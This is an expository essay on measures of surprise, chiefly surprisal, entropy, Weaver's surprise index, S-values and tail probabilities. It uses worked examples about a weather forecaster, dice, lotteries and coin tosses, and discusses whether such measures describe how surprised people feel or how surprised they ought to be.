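# Measuring surprise: probability-based measures and the case for describing how people actually reason

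## What does a measure of surprise measure?

A measure of surprise assigns a number to an outcome according to how surprising the outcome is. Most measures base that number on probabilities, using either how likely a person thought the outcome was or how far the outcome changed the person's mind. Psychologists, statisticians and philosophers use these measures for different purposes. In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) distinguished 18 mathematical definitions, most of them variants of one another.

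Suppose a weather forecaster says on Monday that the chance of rain on Tuesday is 1 in 100, and on Tuesday it rains. "Surprise" could refer to three things here. The first is felt surprise, the reaction the forecaster may have on seeing the rain. The second is a property of the rain itself, which people may call surprising. The third is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the rain's probability, which anyone can compute from the forecast alone. In this case it is 6.64 bits.

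### The feeling and the number

Felt surprise is a brief state with a characteristic quality, and it ranges from just noticeable to intense. *Surprise*, an encyclopedia article by Reisenzein, Meyer and Niepel, lists its outward signs: the person stops what they were doing, turns towards the event, and may raise their eyebrows and drop their jaw, and their heart slows for a moment. These signs are often absent and only loosely correlated, so psychologists still do best to ask people how surprised they are, usually on a scale from 0 ("not at all surprised") to 10.

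Asking people how surprised they were has its own problem, because two people who both answer "7" may be answering different questions. In an example from *What Makes Something Surprising?* (Baras and Na'aman, 2022), a colleague says she was surprised to find no traffic this morning. She probably felt little and means that she expected traffic and there was none. When she says her friends threw her a party and "boy, was I surprised!", she is reporting an emotion.

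Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, explains that surprisal depends only on the probability an assumed model gives to the outcome, and that computing it doesn't commit anyone to believing the model. Surprisal is calculated without reference to anyone's feelings. *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025) compares it to coin tosses: an outcome with a surprisal of *s* bits is as improbable as *s* heads in a row from a fair coin. The rain was therefore less probable than six heads in a row and more probable than seven. This compares only probabilities. The further claim that the forecaster's feeling of surprise also lies between those people get from six heads and from seven needs evidence.

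Modirshanechi and colleagues cite a dictionary definition of surprise as "the feeling or emotion excited by something unexpected". They grant that surprisal and related measures come close to this only if we read "unexpected" as "unlikely under the current belief" and neglect the words "feeling" and "emotion". That omission matters, because an event can be improbable without surprising anyone. To use an example from Baras and Na'aman, a tree with exactly 10,581 leaves is very improbable, but nobody who counts the leaves is surprised by the total. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) makes the same point about cases where every outcome is equally improbable. Each outcome gets a high surprisal, but people find none of them surprising.

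### Outcomes, probabilities and credences

An outcome is one way things could turn out. The outcome space is the full list of outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. For Tuesday's weather, the list might be "rain" and "no rain". For a roll of a die, it is the numbers from 1 to 6. Psillos and Stergiou (2024) use the die example in *Probability and Induction* to introduce the outcome space under its usual name, "sample space".

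A probability is a number between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. The probability of a group of outcomes is the sum of its members' probabilities. A fair die lands on an even number with probability 3/6, because 2, 4 and 6 each have probability 1/6. If two groups overlap, the shared outcomes count only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of rolling a number that is "odd or less than 4". The probability is 1/2 for the odd numbers, plus 1/2 for the numbers below 4, minus 2/6 for 1 and 3, which belong to both groups, giving 4/6.

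These rules do not specify what a probability represents. The same encyclopedia entry separates three concepts. The first is the support that a body of evidence gives to a claim, as when seismological data make an earthquake in California likely this decade. The second is a person's degree of confidence, which philosophers call a credence, as when somebody is not certain it will rain in Canberra this week but thinks it likely. The third is physical chance, such as a radium atom's chance of decaying, which does not depend on what anyone thinks. Surprise measures mostly use credences, such as the forecaster's 0.01.

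A person's credences before learning something are called the prior, and their credences afterward are called the posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the standard rule for updating, which is to assign zero credence to every possibility the evidence rules out, then multiply the remaining credences by a common factor so that they add up to 1. Someone who learns that a fair die has landed on an even number lowers their credence in 1, 3 and 5 to zero and raises their credence in 2, 4 and 6 from 1/6 to 1/3 each.

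A surprising outcome need not change a person's wider opinions much. In an example from Rovetta, a footballer whom everyone considers bad scores with an extraordinary bicycle kick. A spectator can be astonished by the goal, attribute it to luck, and still think the player is bad.

### Causing surprise and justifying it

Of the three items in the forecaster's story, the second, that the rain was surprising, is the most ambiguous. Baras and Na'aman point out that calling something surprising can mean that it causes surprise or that it justifies surprise. In the descriptive sense, the rain was surprising if the forecaster, or people like her, were surprised by it. In the normative sense, it was surprising if it merited surprise, even if she felt none.

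They mean justification in a narrow sense. An event can be a fitting object of surprise whether or not the surprise is useful or morally good, just as a bear can be a fitting object of fear whether or not fear will help the hiker. Reisenzein and colleagues observe that surprise interrupts whatever a person is doing, and that even a very short interruption can be disastrous for a fighter pilot or a cat burglar. The burglar's surprise at finding the owner at home may still be fitting.

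Good evidence is not enough to make surprise fitting either. Suppose a traveller in a distant country mistakes a stranger for an old acquaintance who looks exactly like him. Her surprise is reasonable on the evidence, and Baras and Na'aman call it "warranted", but they do not call it fitting, because she did not actually meet her acquaintance.

The distinction between these senses matters because researchers have often not kept them apart. Baras and Na'aman point out that the philosopher Paul Horwich starts a paragraph with what people can *reasonably* be surprised by and ends it with what does and does not surprise them. They also examine psychologists' questionnaires, including those in Ruma Falk's well-known 1989 study of coincidences. As far as they can tell, the questionnaires do not make clear whether participants should rate how surprised they *would* be or how surprised they *should*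 be. The two ratings are probably similar, since people learn what merits surprise partly by seeing what causes it. But a measure could match such ratings because they reflect how surprised people think they should be, and predict how surprised people actually are less well.

A descriptive measure is meant to represent how surprised people are or will be, and a normative measure how surprised they ought to be. If people's reactions keep departing from a descriptive measure, the measure is wrong. A normative measure is much harder to refute, because when people's reactions depart from it, its defender can reply that the people are wrong. Whether a measure of surprise should be descriptive or normative is disputed.

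### Whose credences go in?

There is another choice to make, and it is easy to run it together with the choice between describing and prescribing. Suppose the charts on the forecaster's desk supported a credence of 0.3 in rain. She misread one of them and settled on 0.01. Now the rain has two surprisals:

- on the credence she actually had, −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits;
- on the credence her evidence justified, −log₂ 0.3 = 1.74 bits.

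Both lines apply the same formula to the same rain, but with different credences. The rain is less probable than six heads in a row on her own credence, and a little more probable than two heads in a row on the justified credence.

Modirshanechi and colleagues collected definitions of surprise that all depend on the agent's own beliefs, and they explicitly do not assume that the world behaves as the agent believes. In their opening example, a person trusts a forecast of sun, opens the curtains and finds the street covered in snow. The person's surprise depends on having expected sun, however poor the forecast was.

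It is hard to find out what a person's credences are, because people are often surprised by things they had never thought about. Reisenzein and colleagues describe Mary, who is sitting in her office, expecting nobody, when Bill walks in. Mary is surprised because she believes that Bill is at a conference abroad, but she had formed no view beforehand on whether he would come in. A researcher who attributes a credence to her on that question must reconstruct it from her other beliefs.

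Some researchers therefore take probabilities from a source other than the person being studied. Psychologists of reading, for example, have a theory that the effort of reading a word grows in proportion to its surprisal in context. They cannot observe a reader's credence in the next word, so they estimate a probability from large bodies of text or, more recently, take it from a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared three such models with the words that people had supplied to complete 3,085 unfinished sentences. The best rank correlation between a model's probabilities and the share of people who gave each word was 0.45, where 1 would be perfect agreement about the order. Agreement was worse for the words that few people gave. This may be partly because the human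 data on rare answers are sparse, but rare words are the most important ones for a study of surprise.

Justified credences are also difficult to use because philosophers disagree about how far evidence settles them. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the rules of probability. Objective Bayesians add requirements, such as spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. On the subjective view, nobody can fault the forecaster's 0.01 merely for being low; any fault must lie in how she handled the charts. Assuming that there is a single justified credence seems fairly safe for weather, where there are long records of similar days, but much less so for one-off events.

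Since either kind of measure can take either kind of credence, there are four combinations.

| | Input: the credence she has (0.01) | Input: the credence her evidence supports (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Descriptive:** how surprised is she? | 6.64 bits, a prediction from her own forecast | 1.74 bits, a prediction that assumes she read the charts correctly |
| **Normative:** how surprised ought she to be? | 6.64 bits, the reaction that would match her own forecast | 1.74 bits, the reaction that would match the charts |

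A researcher who cannot ask a person about her credences may have no better way to predict her reaction than to use credences she does not have, though this looks perverse. The method will work as long as most people read their charts properly, but it gives the wrong prediction for this forecaster.

In the normative row, Baras and Na'aman think that neither input will do by itself. They argue from cases about expectations. You walk home on your birthday, pass your friends' bicycles lined up outside your building, fail to put two and two together, and get a shock when you open the door. If only your actual expectations mattered, your surprise would be fitting. They think it is not, because you should have seen the party coming. Then there is Guy, who wakes up with a baseless hunch that he will meet his childhood friend Abigail, and meets her on the subway. If only the evidence mattered, surprise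 would be fitting for him, yet he was expecting her. So they conclude that fitting surprise requires both that the person did not expect the thing and that it was fitting not to expect it. (They also require that it matter to the person.)

Baras and Na'aman offer no formula and prefer to speak of expectations rather than probabilities, but taking the smaller of the two surprisals would match both of their verdicts. The result is close to zero for the party, which the evidence made likely, and for meeting Abigail, which Guy was sure would happen. For the forecaster it is 1.74 bits, which seems about right to the extent that her extra 4.9 bits come from misreading a chart.

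A surprisal of 6.64 bits does not measure how surprised the forecaster feels. To convert it to a rating of felt surprise from 0 to 10, we would need a conversion rule and some evidence that people's feelings follow it.

### What the number is for

Surprise draws people's attention to an unexpected event and prompts them to revise the beliefs it contradicted. Psychologists want to measure the strength of surprise because that would help explain when people learn and what they remember. For this purpose they need a descriptive measure, ideally one based on the person's own credences.

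Statisticians have a more practical concern, that researchers misread P-values. A P-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed if a given hypothesis, together with the background assumptions, is correct. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, recommend converting it into a surprisal and comparing that with a run of heads from a fair coin. They discuss a study of antidepressant use in pregnancy and autism in the child, in which the researchers declared that there was no association because one result narrowly missed the conventional threshold. They compute 4.31 bits against "no association" and only 1.42 bits against "the rate of autism doubles", so the data fit a doubling better than no association. This use of surprisal does not fit in the table above, because the probability comes from a hypothesis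 under test, which nobody has to believe or have evidence for.

Philosophers discuss surprise mainly when asking how evidence supports theories. Einstein's general theory of relativity implies that the Sun bends starlight, and when Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the bending during the eclipse of 1919, physicists were surprised and took it as strong confirmation. The usual conclusion is that the more surprising the evidence, the more it ought to raise one's credence in a theory that predicted it. The updating rule gives the same result. For example, if a physicist's prior credence in the theory is 0.1 and her prior credence in the bending of light is 0.8, seeing the bending raises her credence in the theory to 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. If her prior credence in the bending is 0.2, her credence in the theory rises to 0.5. "Surprising" here means only that her prior credence in the evidence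 was low, and the calculation would be the same if she had felt nothing.

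## How is a probability turned into a degree of surprise?

Many formulas turn a low probability into a high number. The simplest is one divided by the probability, which gives 2 for heads on a fair coin and 6 for a four on a fair die. If the coin lands heads and the die shows a four, the probability of the pair is 1/12 and the score is 12, so the two scores have multiplied. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) start from this function and then take its logarithm, because one would like the surprises of independent events to add up. (Two events are independent if learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged.)

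### Deriving surprisal

Suppose that a surprise function S depends only on an outcome's probability and meets three conditions:

- it falls as the probability rises;
- it is continuous, so that a tiny change in the probability never makes it jump;
- it is additive: if two independent outcomes have probabilities p and q, then S(pq) = S(p) + S(q).

Only one function qualifies, up to the choice of unit. If heads on a fair coin has one unit of surprise, so that S(1/2) = 1, then by additivity two heads in a row, with probability 1/4, have 2 units, and ten in a row have 10. An outcome with probability √(1/2), about 0.707, has half a unit, because two independent outcomes of that kind have a joint probability of 1/2 and a joint surprise of 1. The same argument with cube roots, fourth roots and so on fixes S for every probability of the form (1/2)^(m/n), where m and n are whole numbers. Such probabilities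 lie arbitrarily close to any number between 0 and 1, so continuity determines S for the rest. The function is S(p) = −log₂ p, called surprisal, and its unit is the bit.

Continuity does not need to be assumed separately, because the logarithm follows from additivity and the condition that the function always falls as the probability rises. Additivity fixes the function's relative values at probabilities that lie arbitrarily close together, and a function that always falls has no room to jump between them. Some condition beyond additivity is still needed, since additivity alone also allows wildly irregular functions, but it can be weak. Leinster (2017) mentions in *Functional Equations V* that it is enough for the function to be bounded on some set of positive size.

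Rolling a four on a fair die has a surprisal of log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits, and rolling a four and flipping heads with a fair coin has 3.585 bits. A one-in-a-million event has 19.93 bits, slightly less than twenty heads in a row. Winning a lottery has closer to 24 bits, according to the teaching notes *Examples of Surprisal*. *How to read probability distributions as statements about process* (2014) points out that halving the probability adds exactly one bit. Going from 1 in 2 to 1 in 4 therefore adds as much surprisal as going from 1 in a million to 1 in two million.

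### Average surprisal and honest forecasts

The surprisal a person should expect before an outcome is known is found by multiplying each outcome's surprisal by its probability and adding the results. This average is the entropy of the distribution. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 2.585 bits for a fair die, the same as the surprisal of any single face, because all the faces are equally likely. For the forecaster who gave rain a credence of 0.01, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. Rain would have a surprisal of 6.64 bits, but she thinks it is very unlikely.

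With n possible outcomes, entropy is at most log₂ n. The proof in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) uses the fact that the logarithm curve bends downward, so an average of logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p), and the average of 1/p is n, because each outcome contributes p × 1/p = 1. Entropy equals log₂ n only when all n outcomes are equally probable.

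If "surprise" means surprisal, a fair lottery has the highest average surprise of any lottery with the same number of tickets. *How to read probability distributions as statements about process* also equates entropy with average surprise, but then says that a uniform distribution has maximum entropy and *minimum* surprise, because no value is more surprising than any other. Both statements can be true only if "surprise" changes meaning. In the second, it means surprise relative to the alternatives, which surprisal does not measure.

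Entropy also explains why surprisal is a good way to score forecasts. Suppose the forecaster has to announce a probability of rain and then pay a dollar for each bit of surprisal, computed from the number she announced. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a logarithmic score of this kind in 1952, in a discussion of fees and rational decisions. If her real credence in rain is 0.3, she can compare her options:

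- announcing 0.3, she expects to pay 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.7 × 0.515 = 0.88 dollars;
- announcing 0.5, she expects to pay 1 dollar whatever happens;
- announcing 0.01, she expects to pay 2.00 dollars, nearly all of it from the 30% chance of a heavy fine.

Announcing 0.3 gives a lower expected surprisal than any other announcement. In general, the expected surprisal of an announcement equals the entropy of the person's real credences plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from those credences to the announced ones. *The Measurable Entropy* lists this identity among the basic facts of the subject. The divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same, so a person who wants to minimise expected surprisal should report exactly what she believes. *Modeling as surprise* (2022) applies the same reasoning to a person's beliefs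 and the true probabilities. Average surprisal is lowest when the two match, and it then equals the entropy.

In *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2013) describe Good's score and two others as measures of the "surprise" felt when a datum is observed. They use the scores to look for faults in a statistical model of doctors' skills by comparing its predictions with the answers of 1,000 simulated examinees. The scores may work well for this purpose, but the comparison provides no evidence about how surprised people feel.

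### One minus the probability

Some neuroscientists use a simpler measure, 1 − p, which they call "state prediction error". Modirshanechi and colleagues show that it equals 1 − 2^(−s), where s is the surprisal in bits. Because 1 − p always increases with surprisal, the two measures rank outcomes in the same order.

| Outcome | Probability | 1 − p | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on a fair coin | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
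| A four on a fair die | 1/6 | 0.833 | 2.585 |
| Rain, on the forecaster's credence | 1/100 | 0.99 | 6.64 |
| A one-in-a-million event | 1/1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 19.93 |

Modirshanechi and colleagues call two measures "indistinguishable" when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Suppose an experimenter finds a curve that predicts from surprisal how much people's pupils widen. She can rewrite it as a curve that predicts the widening equally well from 1 − p, so she cannot use her data to choose between the two measures. The exception, which they give in a footnote, is that one measure may fit better if she allows only straight lines, because the relation between the two measures is curved. A rank correlation, which depends only on order, will be the same for both.

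Ranking events by surprise doesn't show how much more surprising one is than another. Between rain with a probability of 0.01 and a one-in-a-million event, surprisal triples while 1 − p rises by less than 0.01. If ratings of felt surprise were proportional to 1 − p, the two events would get almost the same rating on a scale from 0 to 10. If ratings were proportional to surprisal, somebody who rated the rain 5 would have to rate the rarer event 15, which the scale doesn't allow.

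Suppose a forecaster's penalty is 1 − p instead of surprisal, where p is the probability she gave to what happened. This penalty ranks outcomes in the same order as surprisal, but its averages behave differently. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.3 and says so, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If she instead says rain is impossible, her expected penalty is only 0.3, so the score rewards her for exaggerating.

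The third loss is additivity. For heads and a four, 1 − p is 11/12, which is less than the sum of 1/2 and 5/6. The correct rule is to add the two scores and subtract their product. This is one case of a more general rule that Leinster discusses, in which the surprise of two independent outcomes is

S(pq) = S(p) + S(q) + (1 − r) × S(p) × S(q),

with r a number that anyone is free to choose. Setting r = 1 removes the last term and gives a logarithm. Setting r = 2 gives 1 − p, and r = 0 gives 1/p − 1, which is the simple reciprocal from the start of this section less one. All three functions fall as probability rises, and all are continuous. They differ only in how they combine independent outcomes, so the case for the logarithm rests on additivity.

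### Which conditions are claims about people?

If a measure of surprise is descriptive, its assumption that surprise falls as probability rises is a claim about people, and experiments can test it. Bunescu and Uduehi (2022), in *Distribution-Based Measures of Surprise for Creative Language*, reject this assumption because people aren't surprised by an improbable outcome when all the outcomes are equally improbable. Continuity is assumed for convenience, since no experiment can vary credences finely enough to rule out very small jumps in surprise, and the derivation barely depends on continuity.

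Additivity is harder to classify. Claude Shannon adopted the logarithm in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory, because it was "more convenient for various reasons". The quantities engineers work with tend to grow with the logarithm of the number of possibilities. For example, adding one relay (an on-off switch) to a group doubles the number of possible states and adds 1 to the base-2 logarithm of that number. Shannon also thought the logarithm was closer to intuition, by which he meant the intuition that two punched cards should store twice as much as one. That intuition is sound for storage, but it doesn't describe how people feel when they read the cards.

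Additivity is useful for reasoning about risk. In an example from *Surprisals, from Excitation to Code*, catching smallpox has a surprisal of 16 bits, and dying from it, once caught, has 2 bits. Death from smallpox therefore has a surprisal of 16 + 2 = 18 bits. If harm from the vaccine has 20 bits, the 2-bit difference means that death from smallpox is four times as likely as harm from the vaccine.

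Additivity is a much bolder claim when it is about feelings. It implies that when someone meets two unrelated surprises on the same morning, her total surprise is exactly the sum of what each would cause separately. Testing this would require a scale on which "twice as surprised" has a definite meaning, and a rating from 0 to 10 does not obviously provide one. Teaching texts tend not to separate the mathematical quantity from the feeling. *Modeling as surprise* introduces the quantity as one that "simply measures how surprised we are", and *Examples of Surprisal* describes one bit as what you feel after correctly calling heads. *An Interesting Calculation* is more careful about a related measure, that of uncertainty. It allows the measure's conditions to come from physical intuition or usefulness, but once they are adopted, only mathematics may decide what follows. The derivation of surprisal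 likewise shows what follows from accepting additivity, but gives no reason to accept additivity as a fact about feelings.

### Comparing an outcome with its alternatives

In his 1948 paper *Probability, Rarity, Interest, and Surprise*, the mathematician Warren Weaver disputed the condition that surprise falls as probability rises. His counterexample, similar to the tree with 10,581 leaves, was a bridge hand, which is one of more than 635 billion equally probable hands. According to Bunescu and Uduehi, Weaver concluded that an event is surprising only if its probability is small compared with those of the alternatives.

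His surprise index puts this into a formula. Before the outcome is known, a person can ask how probable an outcome she should expect to see. She will see outcome 1 with probability p₁, and its probability is p₁, so it contributes p₁ × p₁ to the average, and likewise for the others. Weaver divided this expected probability by the probability of what actually happened:

W = (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) / p(what happened).

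In a fair lottery with N tickets, each ticket has probability 1/N. The numerator, the sum of the squared probabilities, is therefore N × 1/N², or 1/N. Dividing it by the winning ticket's probability, also 1/N, gives 1 whatever N is. By this measure, no winning ticket is surprising, even if there are a billion tickets.

Suppose a gamble has two outcomes, with probabilities 0.999 and 0.001. The expected probability is 0.998001 + 0.000001 = 0.998002. If the rare outcome happens, the Weaver index is 0.998002/0.001, or about 998. If the common one happens, it is about 0.999. A given ticket winning a fair lottery of 1,000 tickets also has probability 0.001, so it has the same surprisal as the rare outcome, 9.97 bits, but its Weaver index is 1 rather than 998.

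The index multiplies when independent outcomes combine. If somebody loses the gamble and also draws a ticket in a fair lottery, the index of the pair is 998 × 1, the same as for the gamble alone. Surprisal, by contrast, goes up with every irrelevant detail of this kind added to the description of an event.

Weaver's index can be hard to compute because its numerator is a sum over every possible outcome. He tried to find a formula for the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of calls a switchboard receives in an hour, but gave up on what he called "a dreadfully sticky mess". *A surprising result about surprise index* (2024) explains how R. M. Redheffer solved the problem three years after Weaver's attempt. When the average count λ is large, the sum is close to 1/(2√(πλ)). For a switchboard that averages 100 calls an hour, the sum is 0.028, so an hour with exactly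 100 calls has an index of 0.7 and an hour with 130 calls has an index of about 49.

Good considered the numerator of Weaver's index somewhat arbitrary, and in 1956 he generalised it. His version raises the probabilities to some power c, takes their average, and then undoes the power. With c = 1 this is Weaver's index. As c shrinks towards 0, the ordinary average becomes a geometric one, and the logarithm of the index becomes the outcome's surprisal minus the entropy, which is the surprisal the person expected. This difference is 0 bits for any ticket in a fair lottery and 9.95 bits for the rare outcome of the gamble. It is negative when the outcome is more ordinary than expected. As c grows without limit, the numerator approaches the probability of the most probable outcome, which gives a contrast measure.

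These indices have their own weakness, in that they can give a high score to a kind of outcome that occurs often. Suppose one outcome of a draw has probability 0.5 and each of 1,000 others has probability 0.0005. If one of the 1,000 comes up, Weaver's index is about 500, which looks very surprising, even though one of them comes up half the time. Good's logarithmic version gives a more modest 5 bits, but that is still equivalent to five heads in a row.

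Bunescu and Uduehi tested whether measures that compare an outcome with its alternatives identify creative language better than surprisal does. They collected 400 news headlines made funny by changing one word and 268 unusual metaphors, and mixed them with ordinary words from news text. They used language models to approximate the probabilities a typical reader would assign. Surprisal alone predicted which words were creative at least as well as any rival measure, which the researchers had not expected, though combining the two kinds of measure worked best. This is weak evidence about felt surprise, because nobody rated how surprised they were and a word can be funny for other reasons. Still, an index built on Weaver's argument about equally probable outcomes will not necessarily predict better when the outcomes are words in a sentence.

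### Tail probabilities and S-values

One way to handle the draw with 1,000 rare outcomes is to add up the probabilities of every outcome at least as extreme as the one that happened. The total is called a tail probability. If "extreme" means "improbable", each rare outcome has a tail probability of 0.5, which gives a surprisal of 1 bit. That seems right for something that happens half the time. Good came to favour tail probabilities in 1988, after noticing that indices like surprisal minus entropy pass any given threshold more easily when an observation has many parts.

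Rafi and Greenland's S-value is the surprisal of a P-value, −log₂ P, where P is a tail probability rather than the probability of the exact result. Suppose you toss a coin 100 times to check whether it is fair, and get 60 heads. The probability of exactly 60 heads from a fair coin is 0.011, which has a surprisal of 6.5 bits. The probability of a result at least 10 heads away from 50, in either direction, is 0.057, so the S-value is 4.1 bits. The difference is clearest when exactly half the tosses are heads, the result that best fits a fair coin. That result has a surprisal of 3.7 bits for 100 tosses and 10.3 bits for a million, but its S-value is 0 in both cases, because every possible result is at least as far from an even split and so P is 1.

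An S-value measures the surprise of a range of results, such as "60 or more heads, or 40 or fewer", even though the observer saw exactly 60. S-values are also awkward to add. If two independent studies each have a P-value of 0.5, their S-values sum to 2 bits, which suggests a result as surprising as two heads in a row, an event with a probability of 25%. But when the hypothesis is true, about 60% of pairs of studies will have a sum at least that large.

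Rovetta recommends S-intervals, which sort the possible sizes of an effect by how surprising the data would be if each were the true size. The aim is for readers to judge results as more or less surprising instead of dividing them into significant and non-significant. Bickel (2023), in *Statistical evidence and surprise unified under possibility theory*, extends the measure to give the "bits of astonishment" that an agent who believed a hypothesis would experience on seeing the data. Although "would experience" is a psychological term, the number still comes from the P-values of a statistical model, so it describes an idealised agent until somebody checks it against real ones.

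A tail probability can also change abruptly when the underlying probabilities change too little to notice. In a fair lottery of 1,000 tickets, every ticket has a tail probability of 1, because all the tickets are equally probable. If one ticket becomes very slightly less likely, with probability 0.000999, its tail probability drops to 0.000999, and the surprisal calculated from it rises from 0 to almost 10 bits. In *Significance testing with no alternative hypothesis*, Howard (2009) proposed a modified P-value that avoids this jump. One lowers every probability that exceeds the probability of what happened to that level, adds up the results, and subtracts the total from 1. Howard called this an "s-value", but it runs from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to Greenland's s-value, which is measured in bits.

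| What happens | Surprisal (bits) | Weaver's index | Surprisal minus entropy (bits) | Tail probability, in bits | Howard's s-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket wins a fair lottery of 1,000 | 9.97 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The slightly unlucky ticket wins | 9.97 | 1.001 | 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.001 |
| The 0.001 outcome of the gamble | 9.97 | 998 | 9.95 | 9.97 | 0.998 |
| One of 1,000 outcomes that share half the probability | 10.97 | 500 | 4.98 | 1 | 0.50 |

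Losing the gamble is surprising on every measure, but the measures differ on almost everything else. Surprisal is nearly the same in all four rows, so an experiment with outcomes like these could distinguish it from the other measures much more easily than one that shows people only common and rare events like the gamble's.

### Quantities on a continuous scale

A quantity such as temperature can take any value in a range, so the probability of any exact value is zero and its surprisal would be infinite. Researchers usually substitute the probability density, which is the probability per degree near a given value, but density depends on the unit. Suppose the forecaster's credences about Tuesday's temperature follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees Celsius. The density at the peak is 0.2 per degree, and its negative logarithm is 2.33 bits. In Fahrenheit, the same curve has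 a standard deviation of 3.6 degrees, and the same temperature gets 3.17 bits.

The average surprisal also changes with the unit of measurement. A report from Sandia (2022), an American national laboratory, gives the expected surprise of bell curves with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 5 as 0.726, 1.419 and 3.028 (using natural logarithms), and notes that expected surprise grows with the spread. But the first and last curves could describe the same uncertainty about the length of a plank, measured in metres and then in decimetres. If a curve is narrow enough, the density near its peak exceeds 1 and the surprisal there is negative. The measure 1 − p would also be negative there, and Modirshanechi and colleagues define it only for discrete outcomes.

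The difference between the surprisals of two temperatures is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit, because the change of unit adds the same 0.85 bits to both. Weaver's index and Good's extensions also stay the same, since the unit cancels when one density is divided by another. This no longer holds if the new scale stretches some parts of the range more than others, as when a physicist describes light by its frequency instead of its wavelength. Even uneven stretching doesn't change the probability of a value at least as high as the one observed, provided the new scale keeps the values in order. Another solution is to round. If the forecaster's possible outcomes are whole degrees Celsius, each has an ordinary probability and surprisal, but rounding to tenths of a degree would add about 3.3 bits to each surprisal.

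## Why are most improbable outcomes unsurprising?

John and Lisa Robinson, a Tennessee couple, won $533 million in a lottery at odds of 292 million to one. Their win has a surprisal of 28.1 bits, about the same as flipping 28 heads in a row. Baras and Na'aman use the case to argue that an outcome can be highly unexpected without being surprising. Anyone could expect that somebody would win, and to a stranger it makes no difference whether the winners were the Robinsons or the Jacobsons.

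Surprise does not always rise with improbability, which is a problem for surprisal. The forecaster whose credence in rain was 0.01 may well be startled when it rains, an event with a surprisal of 6.64 bits. The next morning she reads about the Robinsons' win, which has a surprisal of 28.1 bits, and is not surprised.

Switching to 1 − p or 1/p won't fix this, because both rank outcomes in the same order as surprisal. A cut-off doesn't help either, because any cut-off that counts the rain as surprising will count the Robinsons too. Mary was surprised when Bill walked into her office, even though she had never asked herself whether he would. Her case counts against a reply that a defender of surprisal could make, that the forecaster had never thought about the Robinsons and so had no credence about them.

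The objection also applies to normative measures. Baras and Na'aman claim that the Robinsons' win does not merit a stranger's surprise, so a measure of fitting surprise should not assign it 28 bits.

### One result, many probabilities

The surprisal of a result depends on how the observer describes it. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin 20 times and gets HTTHTHHTTTHHTHTHHTTH.

| Description of the result | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
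|---|---|---|
| Exactly this sequence | 1/1,048,576 | 20 |
| Ten heads and ten tails, in any order | 0.176 | 2.5 |
| Between eight and twelve heads | 0.737 | 0.44 |
| Some sequence of 20 tosses | 1 | 0 |

The surprisal of a sequence of 20 fair coin tosses can range from 20 bits to zero, depending on which other sequences the observer groups with it. The philosopher Lange (2008) relied on this when a member of the public asked him what was wrong with shrugging off 20 heads in a row, given that every other sequence is just as unlikely. He agreed that the exact sequences are equally likely, but pointed out that 20 heads is much less likely than ten heads and ten tails. If we group sequences by their number of heads, 20 heads keeps its 20 bits because no other sequence has 20 heads, while a sequence with ten heads drops to 2.5 bits.

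This answer is good, but it depends on sorting sequences by their number of heads. A strict alternation of heads and tails also has ten of each, so it gets 2.5 bits too, though most people would find it very strange. Weaver's index doesn't distinguish this sequence from any other, because it gives every exact sequence a score of 1.

The rules of probability don't determine how to group outcomes. They allow a model of two tosses with only two outcomes, "same" and "different", each with probability 1/2. They also allow putting 20 heads in a group with 184,755 messy sequences, which lowers its surprisal to 2.5 bits. That grouping is silly, but we can't tell why from the probabilities. We also can't solve the problem by excluding exact sequences, because anyone who assigns probabilities to "the first toss lands heads", "the second toss lands heads" and so on must also assign them to every combination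 of these claims, including exact sequences.

So surprisal depends on how outcomes are grouped as well as on credences. A defender of surprisal could answer the lottery objection by finding a principled reason why a stranger should group all the possible winners together but the Robinsons' friends should not.

### Doubts about the circumstances

Most philosophers who have written about the problem keep improbability as a necessary condition and look for something to add to it. Paul Horwich's addition, in a book of 1982, is doubt. Let E be the outcome and C the person's beliefs about the circumstances that made E seem improbable. Then E is surprising if

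P(E) ≈ 0 and P(C | E) ≪ P(C),

where P(C | E) is the person's credence in C once she has learned E, and ≪ means "is much smaller than".

*Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?* (Baras, 2018) illustrates the idea with two dice, each rolled ten times. One gives 1642346124 and the other gives 5555555555. On a fair die, each sequence has a probability of about 1 in 60 million. Suppose the person rolling starts with a credence of 0.999 that each die is fair and 0.001 that it is loaded to always land on five. Ten fives cut her credence that the die is fair to less than 0.00002. The other sequence raises it to 1, because a die loaded that way could not have produced that sequence. Only the fives count as surprising, which seems right.

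With the same numbers, surprisal wrongly ranks the messy sequence as far more surprising than ten fives. Her overall credence in ten fives was about 0.001 because she allowed for a loaded die, so its surprisal is 10 bits, while her credence in 1642346124 gives 25.9 bits.

The example also exposes a tension within Horwich's account. He mentions that there may be an alternative view of the circumstances, K, that makes E highly probable and was initially implausible, but not wildly so. Baras points out that P(E) is at least P(K) × P(E | K), so if K has non-negligible credence and makes E likely, E was not very improbable. The natural repair is to require only that E be improbable given C.

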